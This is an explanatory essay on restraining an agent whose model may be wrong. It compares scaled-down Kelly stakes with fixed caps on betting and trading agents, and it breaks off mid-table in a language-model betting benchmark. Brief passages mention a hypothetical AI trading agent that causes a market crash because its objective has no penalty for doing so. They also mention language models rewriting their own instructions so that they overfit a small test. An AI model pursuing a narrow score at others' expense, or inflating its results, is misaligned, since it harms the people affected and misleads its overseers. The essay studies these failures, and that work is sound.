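# Fixed limits or scaled-down optimization for an agent whose model may be wrong

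## Two ways to restrain an agent whose model may be wrong

An agent that plans needs a model, which is a set of beliefs about how the world responds to its actions, including the probabilities of the possible outcomes. The agent may be a gambler, a pension fund, the controller of a chemical plant or a computer program. It uses the model to choose the action with the best predicted result. Statisticians call a model misspecified when it differs from the truth. Every practical model is wrong somewhere, so people who build or advise such agents often make them hold back from the action that the model rates best. Two simple ways of holding back are common in betting, finance, control engineering and AI safety research.

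Suppose a bettor knows her forecasts are too confident. Her model turns each forecast into a recommended stake, a share of her wealth. She can halve every stake, or she can follow the recommendations but never put more than 2% of her wealth on one bet. Both methods are common. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues, 2021), a review of staking methods, describes the maximum bet limit as the most trivial and most widespread precaution, and betting a fraction of the calculated stake as a crude heuristic that works very well.

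### Scaling and caps

An optimizer searches for the best action and recommends x. Scaling replaces x with λx, where λ is a tuned factor below one. A cap replaces x with min(x, c), the smaller of x and a fixed ceiling c. The ceiling limits the agent's exposure, meaning the amount it puts at risk or under its influence, such as a stake, a position in a share or a set of permitted actions. When the agent's estimates change, the scaled action changes with them, but the ceiling stays fixed.

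For a single decision, a designer who already knows the recommended action x can set λ = c/x and get the same action from either rule. The rules give different results when x varies with the model's error. Suppose a correct model recommends x₀ and the faulty one recommends x₀ + e. Scaling then gives λx₀ + λe, which grows without bound as e grows, and a smaller λ only slows this growth. The cap keeps the action at or below c, however large e is.

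For example, a bettor who wins even-money bets with probability p has an edge, or expected profit per unit staked, of 2p − 1. Her wealth grows fastest when she stakes that fraction of it on each bet.

| Probability in the model | Recommended stake | Halved | Capped at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 52% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| 60% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 90% | 80% | 40% | 2% |

The two rules allow the same stake when the recommended stake x is c/λ, here 4% of wealth. Below that point halving is stricter, and the cap has no effect on recommendations under 2%. Above it the cap is stricter, and the gap grows with the recommended stake. Halving still limits the bettor to at most 50% of her wealth, because she cannot stake more than she has, but it sets no such limit for a fund that can borrow. The cap costs her a lot if the forecasts are right. On a bet with a true 90% chance of winning,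 she would earn 1.6% of her wealth on average under the cap and 32% under halving.

An agent can use both rules. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that trades on prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. The agent cuts each stake to a quarter of its calculated size, then checks the order against fixed limits for the single trade, the event and the whole portfolio. Ordinary code outside the language model enforces these limits, so they still hold when a high-confidence forecast is wrong.

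### Wrong numbers, wrong structure, wrong objective

A model can have the right form but the wrong parameters. Uhrín and colleagues give the example of a bent coin that lands tails 40% of the time. The bettor thinks the probability is 45%, while the bookmaker thinks it is 35% and offers odds that return about 2.71 for each unit staked on tails. The bettor's true edge is about 0.08, but she computes 0.22. Her five-point error raises the stake she calculates as growth-maximizing from about 5% of her wealth to about 13%. Halving that stake gives 6.4%, which is close to right, while a 2% cap leaves her well short of the stake she should have made.

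Other models leave out something that matters. European football teams do better at home, and forecasters build this advantage into their models. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models bet on football, notes that the advantage shrank at the end of the 2019–20 season, when pandemic rules restricted crowds, and that older models became biased as a result. More data from full stadiums would not have helped, because those data could not show the effect of restricting crowds. It is also hard to know beforehand how large such an error could be, and therefore how small λ must be.

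The objective can be wrong too. An agent can foresee every consequence of its actions and still choose badly because its score omits something its designers care about. In an abstract included in *New paper* (2015), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the computer scientist Jessica Taylor gives the example of an agent told to win money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash. Wang and colleagues cite a milder case from a 2025 experiment, in which Jang, Kim and Zhang trained a trading agent to predict the market accurately. Its accuracy improved but its returns got worse, and the most accurate version lost 14.8%. Better probabilities don't correct this kind of error, and may make it worse by making the agent more effective at the wrong task.

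### Overconfidence and the optimizer's curse

An overconfident model's predictions are more certain than their accuracy warrants. For example, events it gives a 90% chance might happen 70% of the time, and events it gives a 60% chance might happen 55% of the time. On even-money bets, the model's estimated edges would then be 0.8 and 0.2, and the true edges 0.4 and 0.1, so halving every stake is exactly right. This is the best case for scaling because the model exaggerates every edge by the same factor and the bettor knows that factor.

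Suppose now that the overconfidence is concentrated in the highest forecasts, so that the 60% forecasts come true 58% of the time and the 90% forecasts only 52%. Halving the stakes gives 10% of wealth where 16% would be right, which is too little, and 40% where 4% would be right, which is ruinously large. Calculating stakes directly from the forecasts gives no protection against this. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) points out that *Kelly staking*, the growth-maximizing rule behind the table above, treats the forecaster's disagreement with the market as a true edge. A poor estimate of the edge can therefore make a position far too large.

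There is a general reason to expect errors at the bold end, even when the agent's estimates are unbiased. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose two options are both worth exactly 0, and the agent's estimate of each is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, so each estimate is right on average. The agent picks the option with the higher estimate. That estimate is −1 only if both estimates are −1, which happens a quarter of the time, so on average the agent expects ¾ − ¼ = 0.5 from an option worth 0.

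The more options the agent has, the more it overestimates its chosen option on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for options whose true value is zero and whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates averages 0.85, and the highest of ten averages 1.54. The average overestimate is never negative, because the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. The overestimate on the chosen option is therefore at least as large as the error on the truly best one, which averages zero.

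The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. It weakens more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their original paper gave an average disappointment of 0.22 for options worth −1, 0 and 1. Smith and Winkler (2007) raised the figure to 0.54 in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* after finding a mistake in their simulation.

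In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the choice itself need not be a bad one, and that the fault lies in the inflated estimate of what it will bring. That is fair when the options are fixed and their estimates are equally reliable, but not when some estimates are noisier than others. If one option is known to be worth 0.5 and ten worthless options have estimates with independent errors of standard deviation 1, at least one of the worthless options will look better 97.5% of the time. Nor is it fair when the agent sets the size of its action by the estimate, as a bettor does, because the overestimate then makes it risk too much.

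Auctions show a related effect called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. According to a review that *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites, the winning bids in the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope totaled $900 million, while the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. Some of the winners may have known more than the other bidders, but that explanation is less likely for classroom auctions of a jar worth $8, where the average winning bid was $10.01.

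The same bias affects software that improves itself. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let language models rewrite their own instructions and keep any rewrite that scored better on a small test. When the test had 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on it than on fresh questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

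Wang and colleagues replayed 58 trades under two staking rules, with the same forecasts, prices and total outlay. Equal stakes lost 10.7% of the money. Stakes proportional to the model's estimated edge lost 55.5%, because the largest stakes went to predictions that were confidently wrong. The sample is small, and a few bad trades could account for much of the gap. Regardless of sample size, though, scaling doesn't change the percentage return, because λ multiplies every stake by the same factor. Halving all the proportional stakes would have halved the loss in dollars and left the return at −55.5%. A cap low enough to bind on every trade would have made the stakes equal.

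More data reduces the form of the winner's curse caused by noise, but it does not correct a model with the wrong structure. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example, presented here with convenient numbers. The benefit of a treatment rises in a straight line up to 90% of the maximum dose, then drops to zero at the full dose. An analyst with unlimited data fits a straight line through the origin. The line fits well overall, with a mean squared error of about 3% of the squared peak benefit, but at the full dose it predicts 95% of the peak. The optimizer therefore picks the full dose, where the true benefit is zero. The same researchers also simulated assigning refugees to cities in a world where, by construction, no assignment could raise employment above what random placement achieves. A standard evaluation method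 still reported gains of around 60%. Planners that learn a model of their surroundings can fail in the same way, since optimization can favour actions with overly optimistic predictions (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Safe World Models*).

### What a designer must know

Several fields have worked on this problem with little contact between them. In Kelly betting, a bettor stakes the fraction of wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth if the probabilities are right, and cautious bettors stake only part of that fraction. In robust control, the designer chooses the action with the best worst-case result across an ambiguity set, which is the set of models the designer considers possible. Taylor's quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring portion of a base distribution, a spread of actions that people trust to be mostly harmless, such as imitations of human behaviour.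 Mild optimization is the broader aim of building a system that does its task well enough and then stops, instead of pushing its score as high as possible.

In all of them, someone has to choose how tight the restraint should be. What must that person know to set λ, and what must they know to set c?

The right λ depends on how large the model's errors are relative to the true values. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) derives the right fraction of the Kelly stake as s²/(s² + τ²), where s² is the variance of the true edges and τ² is the variance of the errors in estimating them. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. A Bayesian would multiply the estimated edge by the same fraction before acting on it, so in that case betting half the stake on the raw estimate is the same as betting the full stake on the corrected one. τ is hard to estimate because an overconfident model, by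 definition, understates it. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 test questions, the winning rewrite's true advantage over its rivals ranged from 1% to 51% of the measured advantage, depending on the setting, so no single λ would have suited them all. They could estimate this fraction from a loop's own records, with an average error of 0.10, because noise in test scores leaves traces in the data, but an event that the model omits may leave none. Scaling down also reduces performance whenever the model is right. For this reason, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that making AI systems optimize less strongly across the board will be worth the lost performance.

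Setting a cap requires different knowledge, namely how much damage a unit of exposure can do and how much damage is tolerable. A bettor who stakes 2% of her current wealth and loses fifty times in a row still has 36% of it, whatever her forecasts were. At 40%, the stake that halving permits on a 90% forecast, five losses leave her with 8%. She can work this out without any probabilities, but she must be sure that the stake is the most she can lose, which is true of a simple bet and false of many other things an agent might do. She also can't use c alone to decide which bets to make, because a bet with a negative edge still loses money on average at 2% of wealth, though more slowly than at a larger stake.

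## Sizing a repeated bet by a fraction or by a maximum

A bettor who wants the highest average wealth should stake everything she has whenever her edge is positive. If she does this on even-money bets that she has a 52% chance of winning, she has a 0.14% chance of having any money left after ten bets. Her average wealth still rises, because in that rare case she has 1,024 times what she started with. The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, instead maximizes the growth rate of wealth. It is a good test case for scaling and caps because, for a simple bet, one can calculate the loss from each size of error under each rule.

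### The Kelly stake and the cost of exceeding it

Suppose the bettor stakes the same fraction f of her current wealth every time. A win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets the share of wins approaches p, so the average change in the logarithm of her wealth approaches

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

The slope of this function is

g′(f) = p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f) = (2p − 1 − f)/(1 − f²).

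The slope is positive while f is below 2p − 1 and negative above it, so growth peaks when f equals the edge, e = 2p − 1. If a winning bet pays b units for each unit staked, the same calculation gives a best fraction of (bp − (1 − p))/b, the edge divided by the odds.

The statistician Leo Breiman later proved that maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth also maximizes wealth's long-run growth rate. The mathematician Edward Thorp heard of Kelly's paper from Claude Shannon in 1960 and used the rule first in blackjack and then in financial markets. In *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, Thorp (2006) gives the example of a bet with a 53% chance of winning. The best stake is 6% of wealth, which doubles wealth in about 385 bets. Wealth grows more slowly at smaller stakes, and it shrinks towards zero at stakes above 11.97%, even though every bet is favourable.

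That break-even stake is close to twice the Kelly stake because, for small stakes, g(f) is approximately ef − f²/2, which peaks at f = e and returns to zero at f = 2e. The first term is the expected profit. The second is the growth lost to fluctuation. For example, a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves the bettor 1% down. The exact break-even point is a little lower than 2e, at 7.99% of wealth for a 52% bet and 38.9% for a 60% bet. The approximation fails for very large edges. For a 90% bet, it gives a break-even stake of 160% of wealth, but the true figure is 99.8%.

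Miller (2025) writes in *The Kelly Criterion and Utility Function Optimisation for Stochastic Binary Games* that wealth grows when stakes are below this point and shrinks when they are above it. This is true of typical wealth, but average wealth can still grow above it. If a bettor stakes 20% of her wealth on each bet and wins 52% of the time, her average wealth rises by 0.8% per bet, reaching about 2,900 times the original after 1,000 bets. Her median wealth, which she has an even chance of exceeding, is by then about 1/220,000 of the original, and the average is so much higher because of a few extremely lucky runs.

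The factor of two also depends on the shape of the payoff. Hsieh and Barmish (2017), in *On Kelly Betting*, analyse a bet that gains 15% of the stake with probability 95% and loses 95% of it with probability 5%. The best stake is two-thirds of wealth, with growth of 4.0% per bet. The standard quadratic approximation recommends 143% of wealth. If the bettor caps this at 100%, her growth is −1.7% per bet. Growth on this bet reaches zero at about 1.46 times the best stake, so she has much less room for error than on an even-money bet. Rare large losses narrow the margin, and forecasters have the least data on them.

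### The case for betting a fraction

Many gamblers stake half the Kelly amount, which is called half Kelly. Under the quadratic approximation, a bettor who stakes c times the right amount gets c(2 − c) times the maximum growth. Staking half the right amount therefore gives up only a quarter of the maximum growth, while staking twice the right amount gives up all of it. If she stakes three times the right amount, she loses wealth three times as fast as she could have gained it.

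Thorp adds that the estimated edge is more likely to be too high than too low. People find betting systems by searching old data, and some of the patterns they find are due to chance. Systems that do work attract money, which shrinks the edge, and the rules of games and markets change. If the estimate is twice the true edge, full Kelly gives zero growth and increasingly wild swings, while half Kelly stakes the right amount. Thorp therefore recommends staking between half and all of the calculated amount, which probably gives up no more than a quarter of the growth.

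Half Kelly also makes large losses less likely than full Kelly. By Thorp's formula, a bettor who stakes c times the true Kelly amount has a probability of x^(2/c − 1) of ever falling to a fraction x of her starting wealth. Her chance of ever losing half of it is 1/2 at full Kelly, 1/8 at half Kelly and 1/128 at quarter Kelly. This is a reason to bet less even with a perfect model, so some people may use fractional Kelly simply because they dislike large losses. These figures assume that the bettor has estimated her edge correctly. If her estimate is twice the true edge, what she calculates as half Kelly is really full Kelly, and her chance of losing half her wealth is 1/2. If it is four times the true edge, she is certain to lose half eventually.

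How small should the fraction be? Suppose a bet has a true edge e, and the bettor's estimate ê equals e plus noise with mean zero and variance τ². She stakes λê. Averaging over the noise, her expected growth is approximately

λe² − ½λ²(e² + τ²),

because the expected profit depends on the average stake, λe, and the cost of fluctuation depends on the average squared stake. The best fraction is λ = e²/(e² + τ²). If the true edge is 4% and the noise has a standard deviation of 4%, she should stake half of what her estimate suggests. If the noise has a standard deviation of 8%, she should stake a fifth. The statisticians Rose Baker and Ian McHale published a shrinkage factor for two-outcome bets in 2013, and this expression is a common rule of thumb drawn from their work. *Modified Kelly Criteria*, which treats the winning probability as unknown, also arrives at stakes smaller than Kelly's in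 the cases it covers, though the size of the reduction depends markedly on how one scores a wrong stake.

A bettor does not know e for any single bet, but she may know how widely edges vary over all the bets she considers. If the true edges are normally distributed around zero with variance s², then e² averages s², and the best single fraction becomes s²/(s² + τ²). *The Axiomatic Trader* gives this formula and calculates the growth lost by ignoring it. Full Kelly on the raw estimates gives growth of ½(s² − τ²). When noise and true edges have equal variance, full Kelly therefore gives no long-run growth, even though the estimates contain useful information, while half Kelly gives growth of s²/4.

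The same paper derives an upper limit on the fraction from the formula. When returns are measured in units of their own standard deviation, a trading rule with d adjustable parameters, fitted to n independent observations, has an error variance of at least d/n. The true edges have a variance of at most ρ², where ρ is the largest ratio of average return to standard deviation any rule could achieve. The right fraction is therefore at most 1/(1 + κ), with κ = d/(ρ²n). If ρ is 0.05 per day and the data cover 2,000 independent days, then ρ²n = 5, and a researcher may stake up to 83% of the Kelly amount on a rule with one parameter, half on a rule with five, and a fifth on a rule with twenty. On this account, half Kelly is the most she should bet once she has fitted as many parameters as her data can support. The bound covers only noise from limited data, and she has to assume ρ because she cannot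 measure it. If the model's structure is wrong, the right fraction may be much smaller.

### Whether uncertainty alone is a reason to bet less

Some bettors object that uncertainty about a probability should not change the stake, because expected growth is linear in p, the chance of winning. If a bettor thinks p is equally likely to be 65% or 75%, her expected growth at any stake is the same as if she knew it was 70%, so the best stake is still 40%. *Why fractional Kelly?* (2023) tests this by simulation. When the chance of winning varied around 70% with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the best stake was 38%, and with twenty points it was 36%. Part of the drop to 36% occurs because probabilities can't exceed 100%, which lowers the average chance of winning, and the rest is probably simulation noise.

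The objection is right for a bettor whose probabilities are calibrated, so that events she rates at 70% happen 70% of the time. Her estimates already allow for their own noise. The formula s²/(s² + τ²) applies to raw estimates, which are subject to the optimizer's curse. *The Axiomatic Trader* warns against correcting for this twice. A forecaster who has already pulled her estimates halfway towards zero, and then bets half Kelly on them out of habit, stakes a quarter of what full Kelly would stake on the raw estimates. That is safe, but she gives up a quarter of her growth. An agent whose past forecasts were calibrated may also lose that calibration when conditions change.

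Leaving an outcome out of the model can matter more than uncertainty about the probabilities of the outcomes in it. In another example from *Why fractional Kelly?*, a share priced at 100 has a 60% chance of rising to 125 and a 40% chance of falling to 75. The Kelly stake is 80% of wealth. If the share also has a 1% chance of becoming worthless, and the chance of a rise is therefore 59%, the best stake falls to about 47%. A bettor who overlooks this outcome but bets half Kelly out of caution stakes 40%, and her growth of 0.90% per bet is close to the best possible 0.92%. With a 2% cap on her stake, it would be 0.07%. Scaling handles this error far better than a tight cap because the omitted outcome roughly halves the right stake without removing the edge.

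### Whether Kelly stakes can be too small

Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner (2017) argue in *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative* that the Kelly stake can already be too small, in which case the usual advice to scale it down, for example by half, makes the problem worse. In their example, a bet wins one unit per unit staked with probability 1 − ε and loses x₀ units with probability ε. The Kelly stake, as a fraction of wealth, is (1 − ε(1 + x₀))/x₀, which is always below 1/x₀. If the rare loss is 100 times the stake, the bettor always stakes less than 1% of her wealth, even if the chance of that loss is one in a billion. For normally distributed returns, which allow arbitrarily large losses, the Kelly stake is zero however good the average return.

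Hsieh and colleagues contrast this with a practitioner who bets based on recent data. If the large loss has a probability of 0.1%, a sample of 50 outcomes contains no such loss about 95% of the time. The practitioner then sees only wins and stakes everything, which they regard as closer to common sense. But at that stake a single loss leaves the practitioner owing 99 times the original wealth, and the chance of at least one loss reaches one half after about 700 bets. Their example with a normal distribution is more persuasive. When the average return is four standard deviations above zero, a sample of a million draws leads to a stake of about 90% of wealth. That stake would bankrupt the bettor about once in six million bets, and few people would turn down the bet for that reason.

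The bound 1/x₀ acts as a ceiling that an overconfident probability cannot raise, because it depends on the size of the worst loss in the model and not on the probability assigned to that loss. But the bound disappears if that loss is missing from the model, as it usually is from the practitioner's 50 outcomes. A cap set from outside the model would still apply.

### How much error each rule can absorb

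Let e be the bettor's true edge and ê her estimate of it. If she scales her bets by λ, she stakes a fraction λê of her wealth, and her wealth grows as long as λê is below about 2e. With half Kelly (λ = 1/2), her wealth therefore grows if her estimate is less than about four times her true edge, and with quarter Kelly, less than about eight times. If she instead caps her stake at c, her wealth grows whenever c is below about 2e, however wrong her estimate is. With a 2% cap, for example, she needs a true edge of just over 1%.

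The table gives growth per bet as 100 times the average change in the natural logarithm of wealth. For small values, this is close to the ordinary percentage change.

| True chance | Believed chance | Full Kelly | Half Kelly | Quarter Kelly | 2% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | +0.080 | +0.060 | +0.035 | +0.060 |
| 52% | 60% | −1.23 | −0.10 | +0.075 | +0.060 |
| 52% | 90% | −46.7 | −7.02 | −1.23 | +0.060 |
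| 60% | 60% | +2.01 | +1.50 | +0.88 | +0.38 |
| 90% | 90% | +36.8 | +25.2 | +14.2 | +1.58 |
| 50.4% | 52% | −0.048 | −0.004 | +0.003 | −0.004 |

A bettor who believes her chance of winning is 60% when it is 52% overestimates her edge fivefold. After 1,000 bets, her median wealth is 0.36 times the original under half Kelly, 2.1 times under quarter Kelly and 1.8 times under the cap. If she believes her chance is 90%, she overestimates her edge twentyfold, and quarter Kelly loses money as fast as full Kelly does when she believes 60%. A fraction below a tenth would avoid these losses, but she would know to choose it only if she had foreseen an error that large. Under the cap, her wealth grows at the same rate in both cases.

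When forecasts are correct, the cap slows the growth of wealth, and the shortfall compounds over many bets. With a true 60% chance, 1,000 bets at quarter Kelly multiply median wealth about 6,350 times, against 45 times under the cap. The cap also does badly when the true edge is small, as the last row of the table shows. With a true edge of only 0.8%, a 2% stake is more than twice the right amount, so the capped bettor slowly loses money on a modest error that quarter Kelly can absorb. Scaling therefore protects against moderate errors about edges of any size, while a cap protects against large errors about substantial edges.

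The limit at twice the right stake also appears when an investor misjudges the size of price moves. In *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025) simulate a share that rises by half or falls by a third with equal chance, alongside a bond that pays 5% per period. The best plan keeps 20% of wealth in the share. An investor who thinks the price will triple or fall by two-thirds puts in 46%. Her wealth grows by about 4.7% per period in log terms, less than the 4.9% she would earn from the bond alone and the 5.2% available at the right stake. Lillo and colleagues say that fractional Kelly mainly moderates short-term risk and that estimation error remains an open problem. They propose combining a Kelly portfolio of shares and bonds with one that includes options, and show that a suitable mixture is robust to this error in their simple market.

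Thorp estimated that the Kelly stake in the company Berkshire Hathaway was 6.2 times the investor's wealth, with the difference borrowed. The formula assumes that prices move smoothly and that the investor can adjust at every moment. In October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 23% in a single day. A fall of that size would cost an investor at full Kelly 143% of her wealth, and one at half Kelly 72%. American rules limited ordinary customers to an initial position of twice their wealth, at which the loss would be 46%. A regulator can set such a limit without any view on Berkshire's prospects. But Thorp's model puts the median result after 30 years at about 7,000 times the original investment with that limit and 2.9 million times without it. The limit is therefore very costly if the model is right, though an investor who doubts the model has little reason to believe the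 second figure.

### A model that is occasionally broken

Each row of the table so far has assumed one known error. A bettor more often has a model that usually works but occasionally produces nonsense, perhaps because of a corrupted data feed or a misplaced decimal point. Suppose the true edges on the bets she considers have a standard deviation of 2% around zero. In 95% of cases, a working model adds noise with a standard deviation of 2% to the true edge. In the other 5%, a broken model returns estimates that are unrelated to the true edge and have a standard deviation of 20%. All the distributions are normal, the bets pay even money, and she can bet on either side, so she backs the other outcome when the estimate is negative.

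She would use the formula and halve every estimate if she knew that the model was working, and would expect an edge of zero if she knew that it was broken. But she sees only the estimate, and has to judge from it whether the model is working. Small estimates come mostly from the working model. An estimate of 20% would be more than seven standard deviations from the mean for the working model but only one for the broken model, so it almost certainly came from the broken one.

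| Estimated edge | Chance the model was working | Expected true edge | Growth at half Kelly | Growth under a 2% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 98% | 2.0% | +0.019 | +0.019 |
| 8% | 73% | 2.9% | +0.036 | +0.038 |
| 10% | 23% | 1.1% | −0.068 | +0.003 |
| 20% | about 0% | about 0% | −0.50 | −0.020 |

The expected true edge, which is also the right stake, rises to about 3.1% at an estimate of 7%, then falls to only 0.1% at an estimate of 12%. No fraction can follow this curve. Half Kelly stakes five times as much on an estimate of 20% as on one of 4%, although only the 4% estimate contains any information. A cap does not follow the curve either, but its losses on the largest estimates are small. Refusing to bet on very large estimates follows the curve most closely.

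The results over all estimates, large and small, show how much damage the rare failures do.

| Rule | Growth per bet | Median wealth after 10,000 bets |
|---|---|---|
| Half Kelly | −0.016 | 0.2 times the original |
| Best single fraction (14%) | +0.003 | 1.3 times |
| Full Kelly, capped at 2% | +0.007 | 1.9 times |
| Half Kelly, capped at 2% | +0.008 | 2.2 times |
| Half Kelly, no bet on estimates above 9% | +0.009 | 2.4 times |

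Half Kelly loses money overall, even though it is the right rule for 95% of these bets. The bettor can fix this by choosing a smaller fraction, but she has to go down to 14% to allow for the broken model, and she then gives up most of her profit when the model works. Any of the fixed limits does better. Even if she knew which estimates came from the broken model, she could reach only 2.6 times her original wealth, so the last rule achieves most of what is possible.

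These results depend on the assumed failure rate, but half Kelly does better with the cap than without it over a wide range of rates. Uncapped half Kelly loses money once the broken model produces more than about 2% of the estimates. With the 2% cap, the bettor still makes money until that share reaches about 35%. This tolerance matters because she is unlikely to know her own model's failure rate to within a few percentage points.

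Refusing large estimates does best here because large true edges are extremely rare in this example. A 9% edge would be 4.5 standard deviations from the average, so the bettor loses almost nothing by ignoring one. In a market where bookmakers sometimes misprint their odds, a few of the largest estimates would be correct and very profitable. A bettor who refused them all would miss those bets, while one with a cap would still place a small bet on each. If she can check a surprising estimate by hand before betting, that is probably better than either rule.

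### Combining a fraction with a cap

The best rule that stakes something on every estimate uses both restraints. The bettor multiplies her estimate ê by λ and stakes either the result or the cap c, whichever is smaller. The fraction deals with ordinary noise, which she can measure from her past forecasts, and the cap deals with failures that have not yet appeared in those records. The order matters because capping the stake before halving it would turn a 2% cap into a 1% cap.

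A well-placed cap seldom binds while the model works. In the example, half Kelly reaches the 2% cap when the estimate is 4%. About 16% of the working model's estimates exceed that level, compared with 84% of the broken model's. If the model always worked, the cap would therefore reduce half Kelly's growth by only 6%. The reduction is this small only when the cap suits the size of the true edges. If the true edges and the noise both had standard deviations of 10%, the same 2% cap would reduce growth by 62%. To place the cap, she needs a rough idea of how large real edges are in her market, but she doesn't need to know how her model will fail.

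Professional bettors have used both restraints together. Grady and colleagues describe how Bill Benter, who applied Kelly staking on a large scale, bet a fraction of the calculated amount to allow for estimation error and also limited his bets because of their effect on the market. A large bet on a horse lowers the odds it pays, so past some size, betting more earns less. These limits change with how much other people bet, and they are meant to protect the payout. They would also have restrained bets based on an overconfident forecast, because they do not depend on the forecaster's confidence.

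Neither restraint can grow the wealth of a bettor who has no edge. At p = 50% the growth formula becomes ½ ln(1 − f²), which is negative for every stake above zero. If she stakes a 2% cap each time, she loses about 0.02% per bet, and her median wealth after 1,000 bets is 82% of what she started with. Halving the cap cuts the rate of loss to a quarter. Most real bets without an edge are worse, because the bookmaker takes a margin. If her true edge is −5%, the same 2% cap leaves her median wealth at 30% of its starting value after 1,000 bets.

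She can stop the decline by also setting a ceiling on her total loss, such as quitting for good if her wealth ever falls to 80% of its starting value. Like the first ceiling, this needs no estimate of her edge, and it limits her loss to about a fifth of her starting wealth however bad the model is. But it also stops many bettors who should have continued. By Thorp's formula, someone with a real 4% edge who stakes 2% each time has a 51% chance of ever reaching that limit.

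## Evidence from betting records and from language-model agents

### Tuned fractions on past sports results

Uhrín and colleagues compared staking rules on 2,700 Korean horse races, 16,000 American basketball games and 32,000 football matches from leagues around the world. In each sport, a single statistical model supplied the same forecasts to every rule. They tuned each rule on part of the data by trying a grid of settings, then measured its results on the rest. They kept the settings with the highest median wealth, provided that no more than about 5% of runs fell below 90% of starting wealth. They ran every test 1,000 times, each time shuffling the games and leaving out a tenth of them.

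They tested full Kelly, fractional Kelly, fractional Kelly with a maximum bet, and two more elaborate rules. The first, a drawdown constraint, limits the chance that wealth ever falls below a chosen level. The second, a distributionally robust rule, maximizes growth under the worst probabilities within a chosen distance of the forecasts. The table gives wealth as a multiple of the starting amount.

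| Rule | Median, horses | Median, basketball | Median, football | Lowest, horses | Lowest, basketball | Lowest, football |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 4.11 | 0.000009 | about 0 | 0.00007 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Fractional Kelly | 3.39 | 2.40 | 10.05 | 0.003 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Fraction plus maximum bet | 3.49 | 2.30 | 10.03 | 0.006 | 0.13 | 0.007 |
| Drawdown constraint | 3.30 | 2.21 | 10.25 | 0.009 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
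| Distributionally robust | 2.97 | 1.39 | 6.20 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Full Kelly ruined the bettor in every basketball and football run and in 0.6% of the horse racing runs. Ruin means that wealth fell below 0.01% of its starting value at least once. The four restrained rules never caused ruin. The horse racing model forecast slightly better than the odds did, which helps explain why full Kelly had the highest median there. The basketball and football models forecast worse than the bookmaker, but fractional Kelly made money with them.

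This is possible because a bettor who stakes a fraction partly defers to the market. Let p* be the true probabilities, q the probabilities implied by the odds, and p the bettor's own forecast. If the bookmaker takes no margin, wealth under full Kelly grows at the rate

D(p*‖q) − D(p*‖p),

where D is the KL divergence, here the average log ratio of the true probabilities to the forecast ones. Grady and colleagues give this formula, which means that a full Kelly bettor makes money only if her forecast is closer to the truth than the market's. Staking a fraction λ of the Kelly amount has the same effect as staking the full amount on the blended forecast λp + (1 − λ)q. The blend can be closer to the truth than q even when p is further away.

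For example, suppose an even-money bet has a true 55% chance of winning and the bettor believes 65%. The market's implied 50% is then closer to the truth, and full Kelly loses 1.6% of wealth per bet on average, in log terms. Half Kelly bets as if the probability were 57.5% and gains 0.37%. A cap also moves the bettor towards the market's estimate. With a cap of 2% of wealth on even-money bets, she never bets as if the probability were above 51%, whatever her model predicts.

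Uhrín and colleagues favour an adaptive fractional Kelly, in which the bettor adjusts the fraction to the uncertainty of the forecasts. They call the effect of setting a maximum bet inconclusive, because it raised median wealth by 3% in horse racing, lowered it by 4% in basketball and barely changed it in football. They recommend the distributionally robust rule only to people who strongly dislike risk, because it had the highest minimum wealth in all three sports but the lowest median wealth of the restrained rules.

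This test provides little evidence about caps on their own, because every rule that capped the bet also used a fraction, and the researchers tuned the two settings together. In football, the lowest wealth was 0.7% of the starting amount with the cap and 3% without it. Adding a cap to the same fraction would be unlikely to make the lowest wealth lower, so the tuning may have paired the cap with a larger fraction.

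The design also favours fractions. The tuning data came from the same sports and forecasting models as the test data, so they probably contained similar errors. A fraction tuned on them already allows for those errors. The test had few ways to include the unrecorded failures that a cap guards against.

### A season of football betting

Language-model agents fail in ways that a fixed statistical model does not. In April 2026, Grady and colleagues tested five models on the 2023–24 English Premier League season, running each model through the season five times. Each agent started with £220 and had to make its bankroll grow as fast as possible in the long run. It received decades of match results, player statistics and odds, wrote its own forecasting programs, and placed bets through a software tool before each of about 120 matchdays. It had to place at least one bet per matchday, but the bet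 could be as small as a penny.

The last column of the table shows how much the agents' log loss exceeded the market's on the bets the agents placed. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so a positive excess means the agent forecast worse than the market.

| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Runs ruined | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
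| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 0.016 |
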